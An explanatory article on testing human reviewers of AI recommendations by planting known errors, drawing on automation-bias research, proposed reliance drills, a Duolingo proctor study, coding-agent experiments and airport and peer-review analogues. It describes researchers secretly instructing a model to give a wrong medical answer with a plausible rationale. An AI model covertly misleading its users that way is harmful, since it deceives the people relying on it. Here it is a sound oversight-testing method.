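# Planting deliberate errors in AI recommendations to test whether human approvers check them

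## What it means to plant errors in AI recommendations

Many organisations let an AI system recommend what to do but require a human reviewer to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Planting errors is a way of testing the reviewer. The organisation adds a few recommendations it knows are wrong to the ordinary ones and records which of the wrong ones the reviewer stops. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, but few organisations have reported doing it with AI recommendations.

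An approval record doesn't show whether the approver checked the recommendations. Suppose an officer in a military headquarters uses software that recommends where to send drones, patrols and supplies, and approves 396 of its 400 recommendations in one week. If the system is good, the officer may have checked all 400 and found only four bad ones. But an officer who never opened the map and rejected a few for appearances could have the same record. The problem also arises in civilian offices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of every candidate the software had marked red. The ICO considers those decisions solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

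A tester can use a planted error to tell the two officers apart because the tester knows the right answer in advance. If the software recommends sending a convoy over a bridge that the officer's own map shows as destroyed, an officer who checks will very likely stop it, while one who doesn't will almost always let it through. Experimental psychologists have long used the same method in catch trials, which have a known right answer and show whether a participant is paying attention. In a reaction-time experiment, for instance, the screen may stay blank on some trials to identify participants who press the button without watching.

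### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Any single review has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed recommendation** | Missed error | Caught error |
| **Sound recommendation** | Correct approval | False alarm |

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer stops, so it comes from the top row alone: caught errors divided by caught and missed errors together. The false-alarm rate comes from the bottom row, and is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects or flags. Both measures belong to signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer separates a signal from background noise, where the catch rate goes by the name of hit rate. (The flaw is the signal here. What the theory calls a "correct rejection" is therefore an approval, which confuses nearly everyone at first.)

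A little algebra shows why the officer's approval record settles nothing. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are flawed, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

rejection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 1% of the software's recommendations are flawed, and that the careful officer rejects 90% of the flawed ones (*c*) and 0.1% of the sound ones (*f*). That officer rejects about 1% of all recommendations, or four of the week's 400. The careless officer rejects 1% at random, so *c* and *f* are both 1%, and the overall rejection rate is also 1% however many recommendations are flawed. If a tenth were flawed, nearly all of the week's forty or so bad recommendations would go out as orders. The rejection rate alone can't determine *c*, because it also depends on *f* and on the share of recommendations that are flawed. Planting ten errors gives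 a direct estimate of *c*, because the careful officer stops nine of them on average, while the careless one most likely stops none.

A test needs to report the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but also reject every sound recommendation. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, since ordinary recommendations can be counted in the bottom row of the table only if someone has independently confirmed that they are sound.

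One overall accuracy figure also cannot replace the two rates. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of human raters working with and without AI help. With one form of assistance, their overall accuracy slipped only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the AI model got wrong and rose by about seven percentage points on those it got right. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would have concluded that the assistance made no difference, even though the raters were correcting far fewer of the model's mistakes. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for some of the change.

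### Automation bias

Planted errors are meant to expose automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that people may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

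Relying too much on a machine can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a recommendation to send a convoy over a destroyed bridge. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an enemy column is visible in drone footage, but the officer never looks because the software raises no alert.

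In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters made the aid stay silent on six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. They told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

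Two other results from the same experiment help explain why someone would plant errors. Students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it, so their total score did not reveal the problem. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. On a questionnaire they would have appeared mildly sceptical, yet they followed the aid most of the times that a reliable gauge on the same screen contradicted it.

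Whether errors of commission or omission are more common seems to depend on the task. Skitka's students made more errors of commission. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes, participants made somewhat more errors of omission, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three task conditions. When the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no such software. A test that plants only bad advice therefore misses errors of omission. To test for those, the tester has to suppress a warning that the system would normally give and see whether the reviewer finds the danger unaided.

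Experience does little to protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that both experts and novices grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. A headquarters officer with 400 recommendations to get through in a week faces the same competing demands.

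### The reliance drill

Planting known items in people's work long predates modern AI. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers gave radar operators and factory inspectors artificial signals because real targets were too rare to keep them alert. Airports later adopted threat image projection, software that adds stored images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Companies now send their own employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks.

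*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an equivalent of phishing simulations for AI advice. A reliance drill secretly worsens an AI system's advice to see whether its user still follows it. Users who recognise and reject the mistakes pass, and the rest are flagged as possibly over-reliant. The paper defines over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Under this definition, approving a planted mistake is evidence of over-reliance only if the reviewer could have spotted it without the AI.

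The paper describes a five-step pipeline and illustrates it with doctors who use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails.

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake must not be too obvious, but it has to be serious enough that missing it matters. Where accuracy is everything, as with medical advice, one small error will do. Where speed counts too, a quick and slightly inaccurate answer may still beat a slow human one, so the tester must judge how bad the advice has to be before following it counts as a failure. If no clear threshold exists, the authors suggest planting mistakes of varying severity and looking at which ones go unnoticed. A tester can edit the AI's output by hand or give the model hidden instructions to mislead. With such instructions, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini attributed a heart sound typical of a hole between the heart's upper chambers to a narrowed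 valve, and supplied a plausible explanation. Without them it usually answered correctly.

2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill in the middle of normal work gives the truest picture of behaviour and carries the most danger. How far to go depends on how sure the tester is of being able to halt the drill before it does harm. For the emails the danger is low, because the system can block any message containing a planted error, and doctors can suspend the drills when something urgent comes in. In some settings the authors consider it always too high. They name nuclear command and control, and they would confine military drills to a training environment.

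3. **Conduct the drill.** The assistant inserts a small medical inaccuracy into perhaps one email in every thousand, and a doctor who tries to send it receives a flag. At that rate a doctor who answers fifty emails a day would meet a planted error about once every twenty working days.

4. **Monitor collateral harm.** If a user has acted on the faulty advice, someone must find the consequences and put them right. The authors also worry about morale, about staff who turn to unmonitored AI tools to escape the drills, and about users who over-correct and start rejecting good advice. They recommend a debriefing after every drill.

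5. **Correct over-reliance.** The response starts with a warning and escalates to a training course. If many people fail, the organisation should suspect the process rather than the individuals. It might add fail-safes to the way decisions are made or, at the extreme, take the AI out of the workplace.

All of this is a proposal, though the paper outlines a randomised trial in which 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and a second with it. A third would have the same AI help plus a drill, in which they would receive false advice on one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. If the third group then relied less on bad advice than the second, without doing worse overall, the drill would have worked as training. The trial would not establish whether people who fail a drill are the ones who miss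 real errors, which an organisation using drills to assess its reviewers would most want to know.

### Attempts since the proposal

Hunter and colleagues report no results, and no published account of their trial seems to exist. The nearest thing to a reliance drill in a working organisation comes from Duolingo's online English exam. An AI model flags test takers whose keystrokes suggest that they are copying text, and a human proctor reviews the video and decides whether to uphold the alert. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake copying alerts to 170 exam sessions that the model had not flagged and proctors had already cleared, then put these sessions in the normal review queue without telling the proctors. The test takers already held certified scores, so a wrongly upheld alert could not hurt anyone.

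The proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines to tell proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round, with 170 different sessions, they rejected 71% of the fake alerts, and their rejections of genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%. They may have been dismissing more cases of real cheating, or more of the model's own false accusations. Nobody had established which of the genuine alerts were correct, so the bottom row of the table stayed uncertain. The rounds were also several months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have changed.

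In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts against Western test takers but only 18% of those against Chinese test takers, a difference that would have been hard to find any other way. The groups were small, with 25 and 28 people, but the difference was statistically significant. So a catch rate can depend heavily on which cases contain the planted errors.

Most of the other evidence comes from experiments with volunteers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) gave people an AI assistant for reporting illegal posts online, planted one error per participant and debriefed them afterwards. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study in which researchers lowered an AI's accuracy in classifying heart sounds from 90% to zero in steps. Only 12.5% of the 48 physicians mentioned, without being asked, that it had got worse. Such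 studies show what people do in an unfamiliar task for an hour or so. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of theory or artificial tasks like these, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs.

Regulation may push organisations to run their own tests. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret and override the outputs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to trials of whether overseers detect erroneous outputs. In Britain, the ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for ensuring that a reviewer's input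 is meaningful, but gives no instructions for doing it.

An organisation that wants to plant errors must first decide what a caught or missed error will measure. It then has to write errors that resemble the system's own mistakes, and decide how many to plant and how often. It must also choose whether to run the test in a simulator, in a staff exercise, on a replay of closed cases like Duolingo's, or in live work. A catch rate of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often competent reviewers catch errors when a machine misleads them. Reviewers who learn of the test will work differently, and the organisation has to allow for that. Finally, it must stop any planted error that the reviewer misses before it can cause harm.

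## What a caught or missed error shows about the reviewer

When an officer approves a convoy over a destroyed bridge, the tester knows that the check failed but not why. The officer may not have opened the map, or may not have known the symbol for a destroyed bridge. The officer may also have seen the problem and approved the route anyway because the convoy was already late. A course on map symbols would help an officer who misread the map, but not one who was afraid to cause a delay.

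A caught error is ambiguous evidence too. An officer who stops the convoy may have compared the route with the map, disliked something unrelated, or noticed that the wording differed from the software's usual style. Each explanation can be tested with a control.

| Result | What may have happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The reviewer never looked at the evidence | Access logs of what the reviewer opened |
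| Miss | The reviewer lacked the knowledge or data to see the error | The same problem, solved without AI |
| Miss | The reviewer saw the error and approved anyway | A written reason, or questions straight after the decision |
| Catch | The reviewer checked and found the error | A written reason that names the error |
| Catch | The reviewer rejected the recommendation by luck | Matched sound recommendations |
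| Catch | The error gave itself away | A trial with people who cannot see the evidence |

### The unaided baseline

Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant who tries to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A missed error shows what the person did with the AI, but not what the same person would have done without it. If the officer would have chosen the destroyed bridge without any software, the miss reflects a problem other than over-reliance.

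One way to fill the gap is to give the same problem to similar people who have no AI. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid proposed diagnoses to 42 of them. After a long run of correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

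These numbers put a floor under the share of misses that the advice caused. Write *u* for the share of people who succeed unaided and *c* for the catch rate with the AI. At least *u* − *c* of the reviewers must be people who would have succeeded alone but missed the error with the AI. As a share of all misses, that is

(*u* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *u* is 93% and *c* is 57%, so the wrong advice accounts for at least 83% of the misses, or about 15 of the 18. This estimate is rough because the unaided group had only 14 students, and one more failure among them would have lowered it from 15 misses to 12. It also doesn't show which students would have succeeded alone.

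A tester can check whether a particular person relied on AI advice by asking for their answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. If the first answer already matches the advice, the tester can't tell reliance from agreement. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied a similar measure to teams answering questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, though the figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

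Such low figures may not carry over to an approver who sees the recommendation first. Committing to an answer makes people think the problem through, and researchers have tried similar techniques to reduce over-reliance. Approving is also a different task from solving, and an officer who couldn't plan a supply route may still notice that a bridge is down. It therefore makes sense to run a second baseline, giving comparable officers the flawed recommendation and telling them to look for a mistake in it. If most of them can't find it, a miss in the real test is only weak evidence that the approver wasn't diligent.

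### What access logs can establish

Manzey and colleagues hid each gauge until the student clicked on it, so their log recorded which gauges each student had opened. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a reading they needed to refute it, and the other 11 had opened all the necessary readings.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis, six of them after an incomplete check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them couldn't report it correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The fifth student could describe the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway, for no clear reason.

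A log can therefore prove that a reviewer didn't look, but not that the reviewer took anything in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research which found that people who verify more follow wrong advice less often, so a log is still worth keeping. Whether people seem to check more or less can depend on the measure, though. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, participants warned about system errors clicked more than the control group at one level of the data (33 times against 28, on average) but spent about half as long there. People within each group varied widely.

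### Checks that could not have found the error

The most detailed recent account of how checking fails is a software development study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. They logged every action and tracked gaze with smart glasses. For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, visibly broken code in two, and code with a silent defect in two. The silent defects passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing over their work. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

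Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was data, or 39%. Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

- In 6 tasks, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread it in 5 of these, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in 4, and fixed it in 26.
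- In the remaining 2, they found and fixed the defect by reading and editing the code.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. A reviewer could rerun the example, or run a sensible test with a cancelled charge, and still miss the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

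People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably separated hits from misses. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

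After three tasks the researchers showed participants their results. The share of tasks with some extra checking then stayed at about 91%, but the checks were better aimed, and the success rate rose from 28% to 51%. The preceding task also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so that result is no more than suggestive.

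The study has no unaided baseline, which makes some of the misses hard to interpret. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so knowledge probably mattered, though these groups had only six and seven members. Success also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on another. In the hardest task, a careful person could easily miss that the agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", which made the program merge classes that ran back to back.

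Before planting an error, a tester in a headquarters should write down which piece of evidence would expose it. If an officer opens the weather report, the fuel table and the threat overview, the log will show a lot of activity, but none of those documents would reveal a destroyed bridge.

### Written reasons and later questions

A written reason can show whether the reviewer found the relevant evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had 12 people judge answers from a web-browsing agent and explain each verdict. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Similarly, an officer who writes "sensible route, good timing" gives no sign of having checked the bridge, while one who writes "bridge down since Tuesday" almost certainly checked it.

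Reviewers' reasons can also show that they noticed a problem and let it pass. In an earlier round of the same research, one participant noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website to compare ticket prices, and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that a list contained five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that treats being able to tell good advice from bad as separate from acting on the difference, which these two participants didn't do.

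Asking reviewers for a reason can distort the test. If the request appears only with planted errors, it gives them away, so the tester has to ask about a random sample of approvals and rejections. Having to write a reason may also make people check more carefully than usual. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing how well employees work with AI, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) suggest waiting until the person has submitted the work. The tester then locks the work, switches off the AI and asks short questions about it. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the work, even when the work is wrong.

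In the convoy example, the officer might be asked which bridge the convoy will cross and what condition the bridge is in. An officer who answers "destroyed" knew and approved the convoy anyway, while one who answers "intact" either didn't check or misread the map, and the log can help show which. This method depends on honest answers, and someone who approved the convoy to please a superior may not admit it. Comparing responses to similar errors with and without a tight deadline would show the effect of time pressure without depending on officers' honesty.

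### Luck and giveaways

A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random has a 65% chance of stopping at least one of ten planted errors. The catch rate therefore needs a false-alarm rate beside it, as Peh and colleagues also argue. To get one, the tester pairs each planted error with a sound recommendation of similar length, subject and difficulty, such as another convoy over a bridge that is still standing. An officer who rejects both hasn't detected anything. (Signal detection theory can combine the two rates into a single discrimination score.)

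Matching doesn't help if the planted error is clumsy, since an officer could then reject it on sight, approve its sound twin and look like an excellent checker. Peh and colleagues face a similar problem, because a candidate in their tests may pass by copying the AI's answer. They estimate how often the best low-effort strategy succeeds and call this the item's floor. With *g* for the floor and *F* for the share of people who really have the skill, the pass rate is

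*F* + (1 − *F*) × *g*

The same arithmetic works for planted errors if *g* is the chance that someone who doesn't check stops the error anyway. If half of a trial group reject the convoy without seeing the map, a catch rate of 75% among reviewers would mean that only half of them found the error. Small trials can't rule out a high *g*. If none of five people stop the error, *g* could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that *g* is below 10% takes a trial of 29 people in which nobody stops the error.

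### Recommendations with no single right answer

A destroyed bridge is an easy case because everyone agrees that a convoy can't cross it, but many command recommendations have no agreed right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that even for web searches, "insufficient information" was a valid verdict on several tasks, and people changed their idea of a correct result as they worked.

It helps to separate factual errors, broken constraints and poor judgement. A recommendation that treats the destroyed bridge as intact contains a factual error. One that sends a patrol into an area the commander has closed, or a vehicle further than its fuel allows, breaks a constraint. Committing the reserve at dawn instead of waiting for better intelligence may be poor judgement, but experienced officers could disagree about it.

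Peh and colleagues propose four useful conditions for counting an error as serious. The error must be in the delivered work or in the recorded use of the AI. It must lead the recipient to act wrongly, or harm or embarrass the organisation. A marker must be able to point to it. It must also be one that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. Factual errors and broken constraints can meet all four conditions if the reviewer had access to the relevant fact or rule. Most questions of judgement fail the last two.

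A tester could still count approval of an extreme misjudgement as a missed error if a panel of officers worked on the problem independently and none of them chose anything like it. Hunter and colleagues suggest varying the severity of the planted mistakes, but approving a mild one, such as a slight overemphasis on a harmless signal, may be a defensible opinion. Rejections need the same care, since an officer may turn down a supposedly sound recommendation for a reason the tester didn't know about. Peh and colleagues would refer such disputes to the test's owner and not count them against the officer until the owner decides.

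A test that scores only clear errors can miss poor judgment. An officer could catch every false fact and forbidden area and still approve a plan that is accurate and permitted but unwise.

### One reviewer or the whole chain

A commander may be right to approve a plan that the staff has checked without personally checking the bridges, because verifying every route and fuel figure would leave no time to command. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that people at several levels can share the oversight of an AI system, and that this is often necessary, but they add that an organisation must explicitly assign each task. A commander can therefore reasonably rely on a check only if somebody has been assigned to make it.

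The tester can respond by testing the whole approval chain. The tester plants the error where the software's recommendation first reaches the headquarters, then records whether anyone stops it before it becomes an order, and at which desk. If three people each caught half of all errors independently, together they would stop 87.5%. In practice they may stop fewer because each assumes the others have checked, and a test of the whole chain captures that effect. When an error gets through because nobody was assigned to compare routes with bridge reports, the organisation has failed, and the commander's signature is a poor measure of how diligent the commander was.

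If the staff stops every planted error, the chain does well on the test, but the commander never sees one, so the result may show nothing about the commander. Where the commander's approval is meant to be a separate safeguard, the tester has to insert some errors after the staff's review. These errors should involve matters the commander has not delegated, such as a limit on civilian risk that the commander set personally. Even then, the plan arrives with the staff's apparent endorsement, so a miss may reflect trust in the staff rather than in the software.

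## Writing planted errors that resemble real ones

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the software's real mistakes. They must look natural and also be of a kind that the software often makes. If the software usually errs by working from last week's fuel figures, but every planted error concerns a destroyed bridge, the scores will measure only how well officers check bridges.

### Starting from the system's own mistakes

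The best starting point is a log of errors the system has made in real work. Some can be found in incident reports, and others in rejected recommendations, once someone has confirmed that the rejection was right. Neither source includes the errors that everybody missed and that did no visible harm, although these are the most useful for testing reviewers. To find them, the tester can ask someone who had no part in the original recommendations or approvals to check a random sample of approved recommendations from scratch, say 300 from the past few months.

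The tester then sorts the errors by type. Six types probably cover most of what goes wrong in a written recommendation.

| Type | Example in a convoy recommendation | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | It cites an engineers' report that doesn't exist | A search for the report number |
| Outdated data | It relies on Monday's bridge report, though the bridge fell on Tuesday | The latest report |
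| Wrong identity or unit | It confuses two villages with similar names, or litres with gallons | The grid reference or the original table |
| Omitted option | It compares two slow roads and leaves out a fast, open one | The map |
| Broken constraint | It crosses an area that the commander has closed | The commander's order |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Its own comparison favours the south road, but it recommends the north | A careful reading of the comparison |

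A real source can also fail to support the claim that cites it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a method for testing AI models' judgement in science, has students decide separately whether each citation exists and whether it supports the claim. An officer who confirms only that the engineers' report exists would miss this kind of error.

The number of planted errors of each type should reflect how often that type occurs and how much harm it does. Suppose a log of 100 errors contains 50 cases of outdated data, 40 conclusions that don't follow and 10 broken constraints. Twenty planted errors in the same proportions would include ten, eight and two of these types. But two errors are too few to show how well officers catch broken constraints, which may be the most dangerous type. If the tester judges a broken constraint to be five times as harmful as either of the others, multiplying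 frequency by harm gives weights of 50, 40 and 50, so the 20 planted errors would be split into about seven, six and seven.

The overall catch rate then needs a correction, because broken constraints are far more common in the stock than in real work. Suppose an officer stops six of the seven errors of outdated data, three of the six faulty conclusions and all seven broken constraints. That is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Weighted by how often each type occurs in the log, the catch rate is

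0.5 × 6/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 + 0.1 × 7/7 ≈ 73%

The log also needs refreshing whenever the organisation updates its software. Lavinda cites a study in which only 7% of a 2023 sample of 115 medical references generated by ChatGPT were both authentic and accurate. Planted errors based on such a log would consist largely of invented sources, while a newer model may make quite different mistakes.

### Three ways of making an error

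Reusing a real past error guarantees that the mistake itself is realistic. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) used a published paper on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure in which they had already found 37 discrepancies. Some were errors in simple arithmetic, such as a table that gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies, and 62% found none. The readers collectively found two that the researchers had missed, bringing the total to 39, but each reader found only 4.7% of these on average.

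Reviewers may remember a reused case. An old recommendation may also contain past dates, old unit names or a layout that the software no longer uses. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* trained junior doctors on papers with deliberate errors, and used papers from 2004 to 2007 so that the trainees were unlikely to have read them. A tester in a headquarters can change names and dates, though every change may introduce a new inconsistency. If the log consists mainly of errors that somebody caught at the time, the reused errors will probably be easier to catch than those people missed.

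Editing a sound recommendation by hand gives the tester more control, and the original can serve as the comparison for measuring false alarms. Lavinda's rule is to change exactly one fact, because if the wording, tone or length changes too, nobody can be sure what the reader reacted to. Even in Lavinda's own pilot, which tested a chatbot, three of the five flawed versions contained another change, such as an added statement about purity.

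Hand editing often leaves inconsistencies. If the tester lowers a fuel figure but forgets the total further down, an officer can spot the mismatch without opening the fuel report. Testers may also keep writing the kinds of error that come to mind most easily. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a more systematic method of putting ten errors into each manuscript by violating the standard checklists for reporting medical research. A headquarters could do the same with its planning checklist, but the log should still determine how many errors of each type to use.

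The third method is to prompt the model to err, as Hunter and colleagues did with hidden instructions to mislead. It is quick, and the model writes in its usual style and supplies a plausible argument for the wrong answer. But the model may exaggerate the error, hedge in an unusual way or add an unrequested second error. It may also repeat one trick across a batch, which reviewers would soon learn to spot. Someone therefore has to check every line of the output. The tester can avoid some of these problems by keeping the model's normal instructions and giving it a false input, such as last week's bridge report. The model then reasons normally from a wrong premise, much as it would with data that was outdated by accident. The officer must still have access to the current report.

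Officers may learn to recognise planted recommendations by signs outside the text, such as arriving a few seconds late or lacking the usual link to their sources. A recommendation's conclusion can also affect whether officers notice the error. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each reviewed one of two versions of a paper that differed only in the main finding. They detected more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments than in the one with a positive result. Officers may likewise be less critical of a plan they were hoping for, so the tester should put errors into both welcome and unwelcome recommendations.

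### How realistic planted images are at airports

Airports provide the best evidence on how much giveaways matter, because many use threat image projection every day. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first asked nine screeners what made planted images look false. Five mentioned threats in odd positions, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an angle in a tray where everything else was straight. Four mentioned technically flawless images of implausible scenes, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

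The researchers then sampled 600 planted images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. Fifty-one other screeners rated them on seven-point scales, with at least 12 raters per image. An average of five or more counted as agreement that a fault was present. By this measure, 24% of the images contained an artefact (a visible flaw left by the software), 26% showed an implausible scene, and 34% had at least one of the two problems. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

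In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the flaws helped screeners find the threats, which these ratings could not show. They gave the images to 83 more screeners from the airport, each of whom examined 150 images with a planted threat and 450 without. The researchers then modelled how often screeners missed each threat, allowing for its orientation, the clutter in the bag and how much of it other objects covered.

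Threats that were out of line with the objects around them were easier to find. Based on the model, screeners would have missed these threats about 6.5 percentage points more often without the misalignment. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it everywhere would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats in impossible positions were not measurably easier to find. The researchers suggest that screeners notice an odd angle immediately, but notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after they have noticed the bomb.

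Easy hiding places seem to have inflated the scores much more. When the researchers left out the images of simple, uncluttered baggage, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. All these estimates are correlational and come from one airport with an older type of X-ray machine. If the same is true of written recommendations, the tester should spend less time polishing the wording than making sure that the errors are as well hidden as real ones. A convoy route that contradicts the map beside it, for example, may be too easy to spot. The tester should still include some easy errors, though. The researchers advise airports to keep planting some threats in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there carefully.

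They also suggest combining images of threats and bags in advance, so that someone can inspect each result before use. This works only where the screener can't see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match the image. A headquarters has the same difficulty, because a planted recommendation written last month must match today's map in everything except the error.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

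Approving a long recommendation is more like peer review than baggage screening. A peer reviewer reads a detailed written argument, looks for flaws and advises an editor whether to publish it.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported an experiment at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the paper was only 600 words long, as Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, recalls in Times Higher Education's *The peer review drugs don’t work*.

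In a later and larger trial, the BMJ sent three papers in turn to 607 reviewers (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. An earlier report on the trial, also by Schroter, Black and colleagues, treats rejection as the right verdict on all three. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

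The researchers had graded all nine errors as major, but reviewers noticed some much more often than others. They most often found biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Errors about the study's context were among the hardest to find. A tester therefore needs to grade how serious an error is separately from how hard it is to find.

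Putting many errors into one document can also make a good reviewer look careless. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the BMJ's reviewers recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. A simple count would give that reviewer at most three out of eight, although the verdict was right and the three flaws were enough to justify it. Planting only one error in each recommendation avoids the problem.

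### Grading and pilot testing

A tester can make a first guess at an error's difficulty by counting the steps needed to find it. An easy error contradicts something on the same screen. The officer has to open another document to find a medium one, and combine several facts or do a calculation to find a hard one.

Such guesses can be badly wrong. The paper that Cole and colleagues used implied that one patient had a negative grade on a scale of heart-failure severity, which is impossible, yet none of the 260 readers noticed. Even the discrepancy that readers spotted most often was missed by 82% of them. Ranking errors by seriousness is no easier, since Cole and colleagues could not agree among themselves which discrepancies mattered most. A headquarters can make the ranking easier by grading each error by its likely consequence, such as a delay, a lost vehicle or a death.

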